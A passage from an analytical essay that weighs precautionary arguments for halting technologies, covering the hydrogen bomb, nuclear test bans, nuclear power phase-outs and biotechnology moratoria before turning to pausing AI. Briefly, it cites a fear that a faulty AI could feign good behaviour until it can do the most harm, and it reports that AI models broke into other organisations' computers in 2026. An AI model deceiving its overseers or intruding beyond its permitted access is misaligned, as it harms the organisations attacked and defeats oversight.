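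The most Pascalian item in the memorandum is a warning that perhaps ten of these bombs might dangerously pollute the Earth's atmosphere. The commissioners gave no probability, but they treated this as a question scientists could answer and expected a tentative answer soon.

Henry Smyth, one of the two commissioners who sided with Lilienthal, wrote that a decision not to build the bomb "is more easily reversed" than a decision to go ahead at full speed. He wanted new negotiations, with an early review of the decision if they failed. This is an argument from option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. It depends on whether the United States could still catch up after reversing the decision, and Dean had no confidence that it could.

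Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would go ahead with the superbomb. The first American one exploded on 1 November 1952 with the force of ten million tons of TNT, roughly a thousand times that of the first atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested its own on 23 November 1955. The commissioners' estimate that an American bomb would take at least three years was almost exactly right, but the Soviet Union took about twice as long.

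### What if the United States had held back?

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, which he wrote after the government declassified most of the committee's report in 1974, he compared the actual history with three alternatives.

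In the best case, nobody invents the Super until Eisenhower and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev are both in power. York thought they were more interested in limiting arms than their predecessors and might have agreed to stop it. He thought the chance of this was much less than even.

In the other two cases, the Russians ignore American restraint. In August 1953, as they really did, they test a bomb that gets part of its energy from fusion and has the force of a few hundred thousand tons of TNT. The United States already has a fission bomb of 500,000 tons, so the balance of power hardly changes. But Americans detect the fusion and start a crash programme. At the pace of the real one, it would have succeeded in April 1956. York thought it might have succeeded as early as September 1955, because physicists would by then have had faster computers and results from the booster.

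York's "most probable alternative world" and his "worst plausible" one differ only in when the Russians succeed. He thought the American test of 1952 had helped them by showing that a much better design existed, and that fallout from the test may have given them clues to how the design worked. In the most probable world they don't have that help, and he expected them to take until 1957 or 1958. In the worst plausible world, they succeed when they actually did.

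| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| Best case | Prevented or much delayed | Prevented or much delayed |
| Most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| Worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

Even in the worst plausible case, neither side would have been more than a few months ahead. York pointed out that going from a successful test to a large number of usable weapons typically takes several years, and that the United States could produce them faster. He concluded that the fear of disaster was "almost surely wrong", and that the small chance of the best case had been worth some small risk.

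That conclusion is also a wager, though an ordinary one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that restraint had a 10 per cent chance of preventing the superbomb and a 0.5 per cent chance of leading to a national disaster that building the bomb would have avoided. Restraint would then be worthwhile unless the disaster was more than twenty times as bad as preventing the superbomb was good. York gives no such figures, and someone who put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent could accept York's whole chronology and still agree with Dean.

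The reconstruction is most useful for showing how many things had to go wrong. The Russians had to build the bomb first, the Americans had to fail to notice or respond in time, and the Russians had to turn a successful test into a usable arsenal. Anyone who says pausing AI will let a rival win should be able to describe a similar series of steps and say how likely each one is.

York had the advantage of hindsight, while Truman could not know when the Russians would succeed. But the advice Truman received already included the main reasons for thinking the United States could safely wait: its stock of atomic bombs and its ability to detect a Russian test.

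York's most doubtful assumption is that the Russians learned a lot from the American test. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records Eisenhower wondering whether they had got the secret from the United States. An aide replied that the physicist Niels Bohr believed they had developed the weapon themselves and used American data to check their work. If Bohr was right, American restraint might have delayed the Russians less than York expected, and the outcome might have been closer to his worst plausible case.

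York also judges the danger mainly by which bombs each side had and when, whereas Dean worried about how allies and the public would react. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, a 184-pound sphere carrying a radio, many Americans were far more alarmed than the satellite itself warranted. They might have reacted as badly to a Soviet superbomb that came a few months before an American one. Eisenhower said at the same 1957 meeting that he had always felt delay over the hydrogen bomb "could have been fatal".

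We also can't tell from the reconstruction whether restraint would have made a war more or less likely. The United States built the bomb and there was no thermonuclear war, but that could have been luck, so it doesn't prove that building the bomb was safe.

### The clean bomb

By 1957 people in many countries were calling for an end to nuclear tests, largely because of fallout. The United States was negotiating in London for a temporary suspension. On 24 June, Strauss, who now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, brought Teller, Lawrence and another Livermore physicist, Mark Mills, to the White House for a conference that TIME said lasted 45 minutes.

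According to the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter *Test Ban* (1957), the three men said that the United States could already make a superbomb with 95 per cent less fallout. They expected further development to make the fallout "essentially negligible", and strongly implied that this would take another four or five years of tests.

The idea had a sound physical basis. Most of the dangerous fallout comes from fission, so designers can reduce it by getting more of a bomb's energy from fusion. Oppenheimer's committee had noted in 1949 that the material around the deuterium could increase the contamination, or perhaps reduce it. Even with a 95 per cent reduction, twenty clean bombs would produce as much fallout as one ordinary bomb of the same size.

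Two days after the meeting, Eisenhower told reporters to expect "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years. He said he would still try to negotiate a test ban, with strict conditions, though a ban might slow the bomb's development. Strauss later went further in an Atomic Energy Commission draft of a joint statement for Eisenhower and the British prime minister. He put the reduction at up to 96 per cent, promised peaceful uses for clean explosives, and wrote that the knowledge gained from testing "may well be essential to human survival".

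This was a forgone-benefit argument. In a nuclear war, clean bombs would spare people whom fallout would otherwise kill, and only testing could produce clean bombs. A test ban therefore seemed to put millions of lives at risk.

Some of the scientists at Los Alamos disagreed. The federation's chapter there, which had more than fifty members, sent Eisenhower a statement in July. Its members accepted that the United States should keep testing while there was no disarmament agreement, and that it should keep testing to make nuclear bombs cleaner if the world was going to use them anyway. But they thought the main choice was between a world with nuclear war and a world without it, and that a test ban under proper inspection might be part of a first agreement that made war less likely.

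The reply adds a missing option to the decision table, but it also needs an estimate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear war that would kill 100 million people, and that clean bombs would save 10 million of them.

Expected deaths with testing and clean bombs = 0.20 × 90 million = 18 million

Expected deaths with a test ban = (chance of war under the ban) × 100 million

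The ban is better if it reduces the chance of war from 20 per cent to below 18 per cent. If clean bombs would save half the victims, the ban would have to reduce it to below 10 per cent, which would be hard for an agreement that left existing weapons in place to achieve. The Los Alamos scientists did not estimate how much a ban would help. But Teller and his colleagues could not assume that it would make no difference, because the London talks were partly meant to change the chance of war.

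The lives saved also depended on who had the clean bombs. American clean bombs would mostly protect people in and around the Soviet Union, while Americans would still face Soviet fallout. Eisenhower seems to have noticed this problem. At the end of the June meeting, he suggested that the United States might share the technology with "the other fellow", according to *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, the source notes for Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. Outside the office, Teller asked an aide to tell Eisenhower that this would not be a good idea. Withholding the clean bomb from the Soviet Union, the country most likely to fire the other bombs in a war, is hard to reconcile with presenting it as a benefit to humanity.

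Clean bombs also had technical problems. York calculated that one would weigh three to five times as much as a standard hydrogen bomb. Designers planned to test two in 1958, one weighing six tons and the other more than eight, and both were much too big for the missiles then under development. Bradbury warned that a cleaner bomb would be less powerful, and Strauss ignored him. Even a bomb with no fission would release neutrons that made the surrounding earth, air and water radioactive. One proposed remedy was to surround the bomb with materials that absorb neutrons, but that would produce radioactive carbon, which a Livermore designer said left them back where they started.

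While Livermore was promising clean bombs, it was also developing a hydrogen bomb for the military that was small enough for missiles. Making the bomb lighter greatly increased its fallout. Continued testing would improve American weapons, but the armed forces would decide what counted as an improvement, and they wanted light weapons for missiles.

### What the pause cost

According to the State Department memorandum of an October 1957 meeting, Rabi told Eisenhower that accepting Teller and Lawrence's views had been a great mistake. He argued that a country in the lead has the most to gain from a pause, because if both countries went on testing, American weapons would improve but the Russians would catch up. Eisenhower recalled often making the same point. Strauss objected that the Russians could steal American secrets, and another official wondered whether they might test undetected.

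In the spring of 1958 Eisenhower's science advisers reached the same conclusion as Rabi. They expected that ending tests would preserve an American technical advantage for a few years, and that the United States would lose it if testing continued. Their reasoning is the opposite of the usual argument that the leader must not stop. It holds when the follower learns more from each test than the leader does, and when the leader can check that the follower has stopped.

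The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped nuclear testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. The physicists had asked for four or five years of tests, and by their own forecast they could still develop the clean bomb after a delay of less than three years. Opponents of test bans could fairly point out that the Soviet Union had chosen when the pause ended.

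Supporters of clean explosives also hoped to use them in peacetime. In *Memorandum for Eisenhower From Cutler*, Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security adviser, told the president that they could dig deep harbours, bring water to deserts, open mines and free oil from non-porous rock. The Atomic Energy Commission pursued these ideas in Project Plowshare.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* describes a discussion during the moratorium about Project Gnome, an underground Plowshare explosion that needed a year of preparation. Eisenhower did not object to the project itself, but he worried that announcing it would almost amount to telling the world that the United States had given up on a complete test ban within that year. Pursuing Plowshare's promised benefits might therefore have prevented the agreement. People who counted only the benefits a ban would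 forgo had left out that possible loss.

The moratorium had ended by the time Gnome went off in December 1961. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground explosions, provided that no radioactive debris crossed a border. This made large excavation projects very difficult, because an explosion that digs a harbour throws some of its debris into the air. Using explosions to release gas or oil from deep rock remained legal, and the United States tried it three times. The explosions released natural gas, but it was slightly radioactive and nobody sold it to the public. The last Plowshare explosion took place in 1973, and the government closed the programme a few years later without having dug a harbour or canal.

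The treaty may explain why Plowshare's harbours were never built, but it doesn't explain why the gas projects failed. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred peaceful nuclear explosions up to 1988 and found some uses for them, such as sealing gas wells that were burning out of control. The benefits were therefore real, but far smaller than Cutler's list suggested.

Some of the benefits expected from nuclear testing were achieved in other ways. Engineers learned to free oil and gas from dense rock with high-pressure water and horizontal drilling, and they continued to dig harbours with ordinary machinery. The 1963 test ban treaty greatly reduced fallout by moving American, British and Soviet tests underground. Anyone who assumed in 1957 that only nuclear testing could provide these benefits would have greatly overestimated the loss from stopping.

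### Schell and Cheney

Later arguments about nuclear weapons were closer in form to Pascal's original. Matheson compares Jonathan Schell's and Dick Cheney's opposite uses of the wager, mentioned earlier.

In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), Schell argued that although nobody could be sure a nuclear war would cause human extinction, humanity had to act as though it certainly would. He reasoned that extinction would be an infinite loss, and that a fraction of infinity is still infinite. He called for the abolition of nuclear weapons.

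Cheney was responding to a different danger, the possibility that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon. The journalist Ron Suskind reported in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that when officials briefed Cheney on this in November 2001, he said that if there was a 1 per cent chance of it, the government had to treat it as a certainty when deciding how to respond.

A 1 per cent chance of a nuclear attack is not a tiny probability, and a government should take it very seriously, but it is a mistake to treat the attack as certain. Suppose that an attack would kill 100,000 people and that a war to prevent it would kill 10,000. If the attack were certain, the war would save 90,000 lives on balance. At a probability of 1 per cent, the war would prevent 1,000 deaths on average and cause 10,000. A rule that treats the attack as certain would therefore favour a war expected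 to cause 9,000 more deaths than it prevents.

Supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq reasoned similarly about weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors later found that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. One wrong forecast doesn't refute a policy of insuring against unlikely threats, since most people who buy fire insurance never have a fire. But the precaution in this case was a war, which was certain to do harm whether or not Iraq had the weapons.

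Schell's argument has a similar gap, because abolishing nuclear weapons could also end in nuclear war. If the great powers disarmed and later fought a conventional war, each might race to rebuild its bombs and use them first. Nuclear war may be much less likely this way than between countries that already have nuclear weapons, but Schell can appeal to that difference in probability only if the stakes are finite.

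### Why it is hard to go back

Rendall adds that a dangerous technology is hard to give up once people have built it. In 1949 Truman could have declined to build a hydrogen bomb and still had the atomic bombs that his advisers thought sufficient. Once two countries have hydrogen bombs, each has a new reason to keep them because the other has them too. A country that disarms has to trust its rival to do the same, and the fewer weapons remain, the greater the advantage of hiding one.

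The US arsenal also grew quickly, from about nine atomic bombs in 1946 to more than 30,000 nuclear weapons twenty years later. By then military plans, alliances and thousands of jobs depended on them. Dismantling the weapons also would not erase the knowledge of how to make them. Schell accepted this in a later book, *The Abolition* (1984), and proposed that countries without nuclear weapons could deter one another through their ability to rebuild them.

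This supports Smyth's point about which decision is easier to reverse. On York's estimates, if the United States had held back in 1950 and then changed its mind, it would have had its superbomb about three years later than it did. The decision to go ahead has lasted for more than seventy years. So waiting deserves extra weight whenever a country can still catch up, although that weight is finite and a rival's lead could outweigh it.

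A country can give up nuclear weapons. South Africa secretly built six atomic bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as apartheid and the wars on its borders were ending. Its government no longer faced the threat that had led it to build them, and the country had no nuclear-armed rival.

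## Checking the argument against nuclear power and biotechnology

When a country gives up nuclear power, other power stations have to replace the electricity, and researchers can estimate how many people the extra pollution kills. Nuclear power is therefore one of the few technologies for which anyone has quantified the harm of restraint, and opponents of pausing AI sometimes cite it as a warning. Biotechnology has a wider range of cases, from a seven-month moratorium to a call never to build a particular kind of organism.

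### How many deaths nuclear power prevented

Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated how many people would have died if fossil fuels had generated all the electricity that nuclear power produced between 1971 and 2009. They multiplied that electricity by the number of deaths each source causes per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours), counting accidents and air pollution at every stage from mining to waste disposal. Their figures, mostly from European data, are about 29 deaths for coal, 2.8 for gas and 0.07 for nuclear power. They estimated that nuclear power had prevented 1.84 million deaths and caused about 4,900. They suspect that 4,900 is far too high, since a United Nations committee could conclusively attribute only 43 deaths up to 2006 to radiation from the Chernobyl disaster.

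The total depends heavily on the death rate for coal, which could be about four times too high or too low. It also assumes that coal would have replaced about 95 per cent of the nuclear electricity. If gas had replaced all of it, the same method would give only about 180,000 deaths. But Kharecha and Hansen have a good reason for choosing coal, because most nuclear stations date from before 1990 and gas-fired stations suited to supplying steady power became available only in the early 1990s.

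The assumption is much weaker for the future. Kharecha and Hansen projected that nuclear power could prevent between 420,000 and 7 million deaths by 2050, but called these upper limits because renewable energy could replace some or most of the nuclear power. Benjamin Sovacool and other energy researchers criticized their paper. In *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality"* (2013), Kharecha and Hansen denied presuming that nuclear power was the only major alternative to fossil fuels. They also denied picking out the worst estimates for coal, pointing out that they had reported averages along with the full ranges.

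A bigger problem for anyone using the paper to argue about restraint is that it measures only the benefit of the reactors people built. Nobody can estimate the benefit lost by not building more without guessing how many more there would have been. The paper also leaves out deaths from the spread of nuclear weapons, because Kharecha and Hansen saw no meaningful way to quantify them. Suppose civilian reactors had added a 2 per cent chance, over those 39 years, of a nuclear war that killed 100 million people. That would be two million expected deaths, enough to cancel the whole benefit. The real figure may be far lower, but the paper's calculation omits the outcome that a precautionary argument would be about.

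### Germany and Japan after Fukushima

A tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan in March 2011. Germany responded by closing about half of its nuclear capacity at once and setting a date for closing the rest. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) estimates the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

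Deschênes explains the method in *Out of phase* (2022). The three economists trained a machine-learning model on German power stations' records from 2010 to 2019 to predict how much electricity each station would produce each hour, given demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and grid limits. They ran the model with and without the closed reactors and found that coal and imported electricity had replaced most of the missing power, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

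This comparison is more trustworthy than one with a world without any nuclear power. The reactors existed, the grid was the same, and the model had to predict only a few years of ordinary operation. The cost estimate is less reliable because it depends on how many deaths the pollution causes and the monetary value assigned to each one. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), put the cost at about $12 billion a year, with over 70 per cent of it coming from 1,100 extra deaths. That is at least about $7.6 million per death.

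The phase-out also lowered the chance of a nuclear accident in Germany, and we can calculate how likely an accident would have to be for that benefit to outweigh the cost. Suppose a major accident would cost €500 billion, more than twice the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima.

Break-even yearly risk, low estimate = €3 billion ÷ €500 billion = 0.6 per cent

Break-even yearly risk, high estimate = €8 billion ÷ €500 billion = 1.6 per cent

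The closures were then worthwhile only if the reactors would otherwise have had a major accident at least once every 60 to 170 years. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 15,000 years, with two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors, about the number Germany had closed by the end of 2019, would have one such accident every 750 years. This fits Jarvis and colleagues' conclusion that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

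In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi studied deaths from cold in Japan after the Fukushima accident. Japan shut down all its reactors and imported more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. People then used less electricity, including for heating. By comparing places where prices rose by different amounts, the economists estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014. Their data covered 21 cities with 28 per cent of the population, so the national total would be higher. They concluded that stopping nuclear power had killed more people than the accident.

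Their method uses recorded prices and deaths, so it doesn't require guessing which fuel would have replaced which. But it assumes that winter deaths would have followed the same pattern in all the cities if prices had not changed. That is uncertain because the country was recovering from an earthquake and the government was urging people to save electricity.

The deaths from cold should also be weighed against the reduced chance of another accident, not against the death toll of the first, because closing the other reactors couldn't save anyone from an accident that had already happened.

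Germany and Japan shut down working reactors, so researchers knew how much electricity the reactors could produce and what it was worth. Nobody has comparable records for a technology that hasn't been built yet.

### Aaronson's warning

In his 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, recalls the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. They were certain that they were saving the world from meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons, a certainty he calls "as misplaced as it's possible to be". In his view, they burdened the industry with bureaucracy, made it too expensive to compete, and so forced the world to burn more fossil fuel.

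The death rates support much of this. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies projected that up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to Chernobyl's radiation would eventually die of it. Kharecha and Hansen estimate that nuclear power prevented an average of 76,000 deaths a year from 2000 to 2009. At that rate, it would prevent 4,000 deaths in less than three weeks.

Aaronson also exaggerates when he says that the activists created the conditions for today's climate catastrophe. Kharecha and Hansen estimate that nuclear power prevented 64 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions between 1971 and 2009. Fossil fuels released 840 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in the same period. Twice as much nuclear power would have cut emissions by only about another 8 per cent.

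The activists' share of the responsibility is also uncertain. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten blamed the deregulation of electricity markets, which made nuclear stations a bad investment, and thought that public opposition only completed the industry's decline. Another argued that nuclear power looks safe today partly because governments regulated it heavily and expanded it slowly. One of Aaronson's readers suggested that most activists must have expected fossil fuels to run out soon anyway, and so could hardly have foreseen the decades of coal that followed.

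Aaronson draws a modest conclusion, allowing that the story could take another twist, for example if global warming turned out to be the only thing preventing an ice age. He might accept a chance of existential catastrophe as high as 2 per cent, which he calls his "Faust parameter", to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. This break-even risk is far below the 97 per cent in Bostrom's simplest model, although the reward in that model is long life rather than knowledge.

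Some readers took the 2 per cent as Aaronson's estimate of the danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), he replied that he had never said so, but gave about the same number for the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

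Because these chances are finite, they can cancel out, which Leben's infinite losses could not, and the decision can then rest on the ordinary benefits of AI. They cancel only if they are about equal. One reader of the first post thought that nobody could reasonably put the chance of doom below 30 per cent.

### Never betting everything

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied to Aaronson in "Kelly Bets on Civilization" (2023). He agrees about nuclear power. He thinks going ahead at full speed might have caused one or two more Chernobyls but would have saved the tens of thousands of people who die each year from fossil-fuel pollution. But he doesn't think the lesson carries over to AI.

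One reason is that people may judge a project by what they know about it as well as by its category. If Osama bin Laden opened a laboratory to make a supervirus, he could not defend it by pointing out that past fears about technology had usually been exaggerated. Alexander concedes that opponents of every technology have some story about why that technology is special, so he adds an argument based on gambling.

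Suppose a gambler with $1,000 can bet on one coin toss a day at double or nothing, and he guesses right 75 per cent of the time. Each dollar he bets becomes $1.50 on average. If he bets a dollar a day, he will have $1,002.50 on average after five days. If he bets everything each day, the average is about $7,600, but there is a 76 per cent chance that he has nothing. After fifty days, the average is about $640 billion, but only because he has about a one in 1.8 million chance of owning more than a quintillion dollars and will otherwise have nothing.

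The physicist John Kelly worked out in 1956 how much to bet so that money grows fastest over a long series of bets. For a double-or-nothing bet, the share is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing:

Share to bet = 0.75 − 0.25 = one half

The table shows what happens to $1,000 if the gambler wins 30 out of 40 bets, which is exactly his usual rate. The order of the wins and losses makes no difference.

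| Share of his money he bets each time | Money after 30 wins and 10 losses |
|---|---|
| 10% | $6,100 |
| 25% | $45,500 |
| 50% | $187,000 |
| 75% | $18,600 |
| 90% | $23 |
| 100% | Nothing |

Someone who repeatedly bets 90 per cent of his money loses nearly all of it, even though each bet is in his favour. Alexander concludes that science and technology are excellent bets, which society should take whenever the stake is well short of everything. Leaded petrol and thalidomide were bad losses, but the world mostly recovered from them. He treats a technology that could destroy the world differently, because developing it stakes everything at once. If humanity tried ten things like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well, a handful of people might die in accidents and everyone else would live in abundance. With ten things like AI at the same odds, humanity would have a one in 1,024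 chance of surviving them all.

Several readers pointed out that the Kelly rule gives the best bet for someone who values money by its logarithm, not for every rational bettor. For such a person, every doubling is worth the same amount (the case in which Growiec and Prettner's θ is 1). Someone who valued every dollar equally should bet everything every time and accept near-certain ruin.

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the rule treats losing everything as infinitely bad and forbids any bet with any chance of it. Taken literally, the rule is another precautionary wager, but Alexander doesn't apply it that strictly. He notes that even the first vaccination carried some minute chance of creating a pathogen that killed everyone, and he doesn't think people should have refused it.

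A finite version of Alexander's point still holds. A gambler who loses all his money also loses the profit from every later bet, so ruin costs him much more than the money he bet. How much caution follows from this depends on the odds. If ten technologies each had a 1 per cent chance of destroying humanity, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving them all. If each had a 10 per cent chance, that would fall to about 35 per cent. Alexander's figure of one in 1,024 assumes that each gamble is a coin toss, and some readers complained that this assumed what he needed to prove.

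### Is refusing a technology also an all-or-nothing bet?

One reader said that Alexander had the comparison backwards. The reader argued that people can pursue a technology a little or a lot, and along several routes, while also researching its dangers, but that refusing it is absolute and makes sense only for someone completely certain that the critics are right.

The claim about certainty is mistaken. Someone who thinks a technology has an even chance of killing everyone can refuse it without being certain of anything. But abandoning the technology permanently does give up all its benefits, and Alexander agrees that it would be depressing if nobody ever tried to create AI and something else killed everyone a century or two later.

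In the casino, a gambler who stays out today still has his $1,000 tomorrow and can bet then. Humanity can put off its decision in the same way only if nothing else destroys it in the meantime. Another reader imagined a one-in-a-million chance of a killer AI and a 10 per cent chance that nuclear war would destroy civilisation within a century. If AI reduced the risk of nuclear war only from 10 to 9.9 per cent, that reduction would be a thousand times as large as the risk AI added. If the chance of a killer AI were also 10 per cent, the same reduction would be a hundredth of the added risk.

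Another objection is that the bet can be made in stages. AI research consists of many separate projects, and a reader argued that the Kelly rule supports starting small, then betting more if the results are good and less if they are bad. Nuclear power developed roughly this way. Countries built one reactor at a time, and after the worst accident the rest of the world could still decide what to do next. But small bets limit losses only if people discover each failure before they place the next bet, and Alexander fears that a faulty AI might pretend to work well until it could do the most damage, perhaps after people had made millions of copies.

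### Four kinds of restraint in biotechnology

In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, or genes for resistance to antibiotics, might escape and spread. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that required stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The US government issued formal guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them.

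This pause lasted seven months and probably did very little harm. Human insulin made by engineered bacteria reached patients in 1982. Even if the moratorium delayed it by the full seven months, people with diabetes had insulin from pigs and cattle in the meantime.

The pause probably also avoided little harm. In 1979 American government scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, under strict containment, and found the bacteria far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. Decades of genetic engineering since then have not caused the epidemics people feared. But nobody could have known this in 1974, and a short delay was worth accepting to gain time to plan.

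Delay can do far more harm when the people waiting have few alternatives. Golden Rice is genetically engineered to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Its inventors announced it in 2000 as a remedy for vitamin A deficiency, which blinds and kills many children in poor countries. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve it for general planting, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

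Wesseler and Zilberman, in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because Golden Rice was delayed. They modelled a government that can wait for more information before approving a crop and can't easily undo its approval. They calculated that such a government would have kept waiting only if the crop's drawbacks seemed to amount to at least $199 million a year, and they treat that figure as a measure of the influence of the crop's opponents.

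The estimate assumes that the rice was available from the early 2000s. Glenn Stone, an anthropologist, and Dominic Glover challenged this in *Disembedding grain* (2016). They found little evidence that activists had delayed the crop; breeders were still struggling to produce varieties that yielded as much as the rice farmers already grew. The first version also contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer one appeared only in 2005.

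If farmers could not have planted a good variety until halfway through the decade, opponents would be responsible for at most about half of the loss, or 700,000 years of life. Ingo Potrykus, one of the inventors, has long blamed excessive regulation for the delays, and strict rules on field trials can slow breeding itself. In one of the best-known cases against caution, the loss from restraint is therefore probably somewhere between zero and the full 1.4 million years.

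In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily spread among mammals. People call this gain-of-function research. Earlier that year, government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and a deadly strain of bird flu. The pause halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later exempted ten of them. The pause did not apply to researchers with other funding. It ended in December 2017, when officials introduced a special review for such experiments. In May 2025 a presidential order restricted the funding again.

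Nobody has a good estimate of how much benefit or harm this pause prevented. While it lasted, the government commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which modelled the risks of laboratory accidents numerically but described the benefits of the research only in words. The question remains unsettled even after the covid-19 pandemic. Alexander lists gain-of-function research on coronaviruses among technology's big losses. A reader objected that the evidence points to an animal market as the source of covid-19, in which case the research neither helped nor did harm.

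Of the four cases, mirror life is the closest to a technology known to be possible. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants. They thought that making one was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody do so unless compelling evidence showed it to be safe. Some of them had previously worked towards making mirror cells.

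They also judged that the world would lose little. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without a living organism. Suppose the organism would be worth $10 billion more than the molecules alone, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than a year of world output.

Break-even risk = $10 billion ÷ $100 trillion = one in 10,000

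If the risk is higher than that, an ordinary calculation justifies restraint here, without an infinite stake. Most of the debate since then has been about where to stop, because some tools that would help chemists make the drugs are also steps towards making the organism.

| Case | Length | Has it ended? | Estimated loss | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | Last reactors closed in 2023 | No | €3–8 billion a year | A small yearly chance of a major accident |
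| Japan's reactor shutdown | Restarts began in 2015 | Partly | At least 1,280 deaths in 21 cities | Some chance of a second accident |
| Recombinant DNA | Seven months | Yes, with rules | Probably very small | Probably little |
| Golden Rice | More than two decades | Only briefly, in the Philippines | Up to 1.4 million years of life in India over a decade | None demonstrated |
| Gain-of-function funding | Three years | Yes, but restrictions returned in 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
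| Mirror life | Open-ended since 2024 | No | Judged small | Possibly a global catastrophe |

### Why averted disasters rarely appear in the record

Every number in the losses column comes from a technology that already worked or had a prototype, and nobody has been able to put a number in the last column. This is a general problem with arguing from history. Researchers can sometimes estimate what people lost by going without a technology, because they can measure what it does elsewhere, but they have nothing to measure when restraint prevents a disaster.

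We can see what caution prevented only when somebody else takes the risk. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. Other countries sold it, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe birth defects, very few of them in the United States. We know what her caution achieved by comparing the United States with those countries, but a disaster that killed everyone would leave no country to compare.

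Any record of survival is also biased, because only survivors can keep one. If the inhabitants of each of a thousand planets developed ten technologies, and each technology had a 10 per cent chance of wiping them out, about 350 planets would survive. Historians on each of those planets could truthfully write that people had predicted doom ten times and had been wrong every time, and so could historians on a planet where the technologies were harmless.

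Philosophers disagree about how much this undermines the evidence. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could never have observed a different result, yet it seems reasonable for him to suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival so far is some evidence that its technologies have not been very dangerous. It is much weaker evidence about the danger of a new technology that works differently.

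Some biases favour restraint. Deschênes reports that 81 per cent of Germans surveyed in 2015 supported the nuclear phase-out. He suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident, whereas nobody can trace a particular death from air pollution to a particular power station. The harm from restraint often becomes apparent only in statistics. On the other hand, people tend to forget forecast benefits that never arrived, such as Plowshare's harbours. A list of cases that includes Golden Rice but omits leaded petrol will also make caution look worse than it was.

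Accidents that people survive are better evidence about a technology's risk than the fact that people have survived. Engineers learned how reactors fail from Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and the laboratory errors of 2014 gave officials a reason to stop and review their rules. When a technology's failures vary in size, the frequency of small ones gives a rough idea of how often to expect a large one. This estimate would not be possible for a technology that could appear to work perfectly until it failed completely, because there would be no small failures to count.

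## Judging the arguments for and against pausing AI

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. People could survive these failures and learn from them, as engineers had learned from small nuclear accidents. The failures also led presidents and company heads to take up the question of pausing AI, though they mostly repeated arguments others had been making since 2023.

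To compare those arguments, we need to know what each speaker thinks would happen without a pause, what is at stake and how likely it is, how long the pause would last, and who would have to stop. Hardly anyone who speaks publicly about a pause covers all of this.

### Lives lost by waiting

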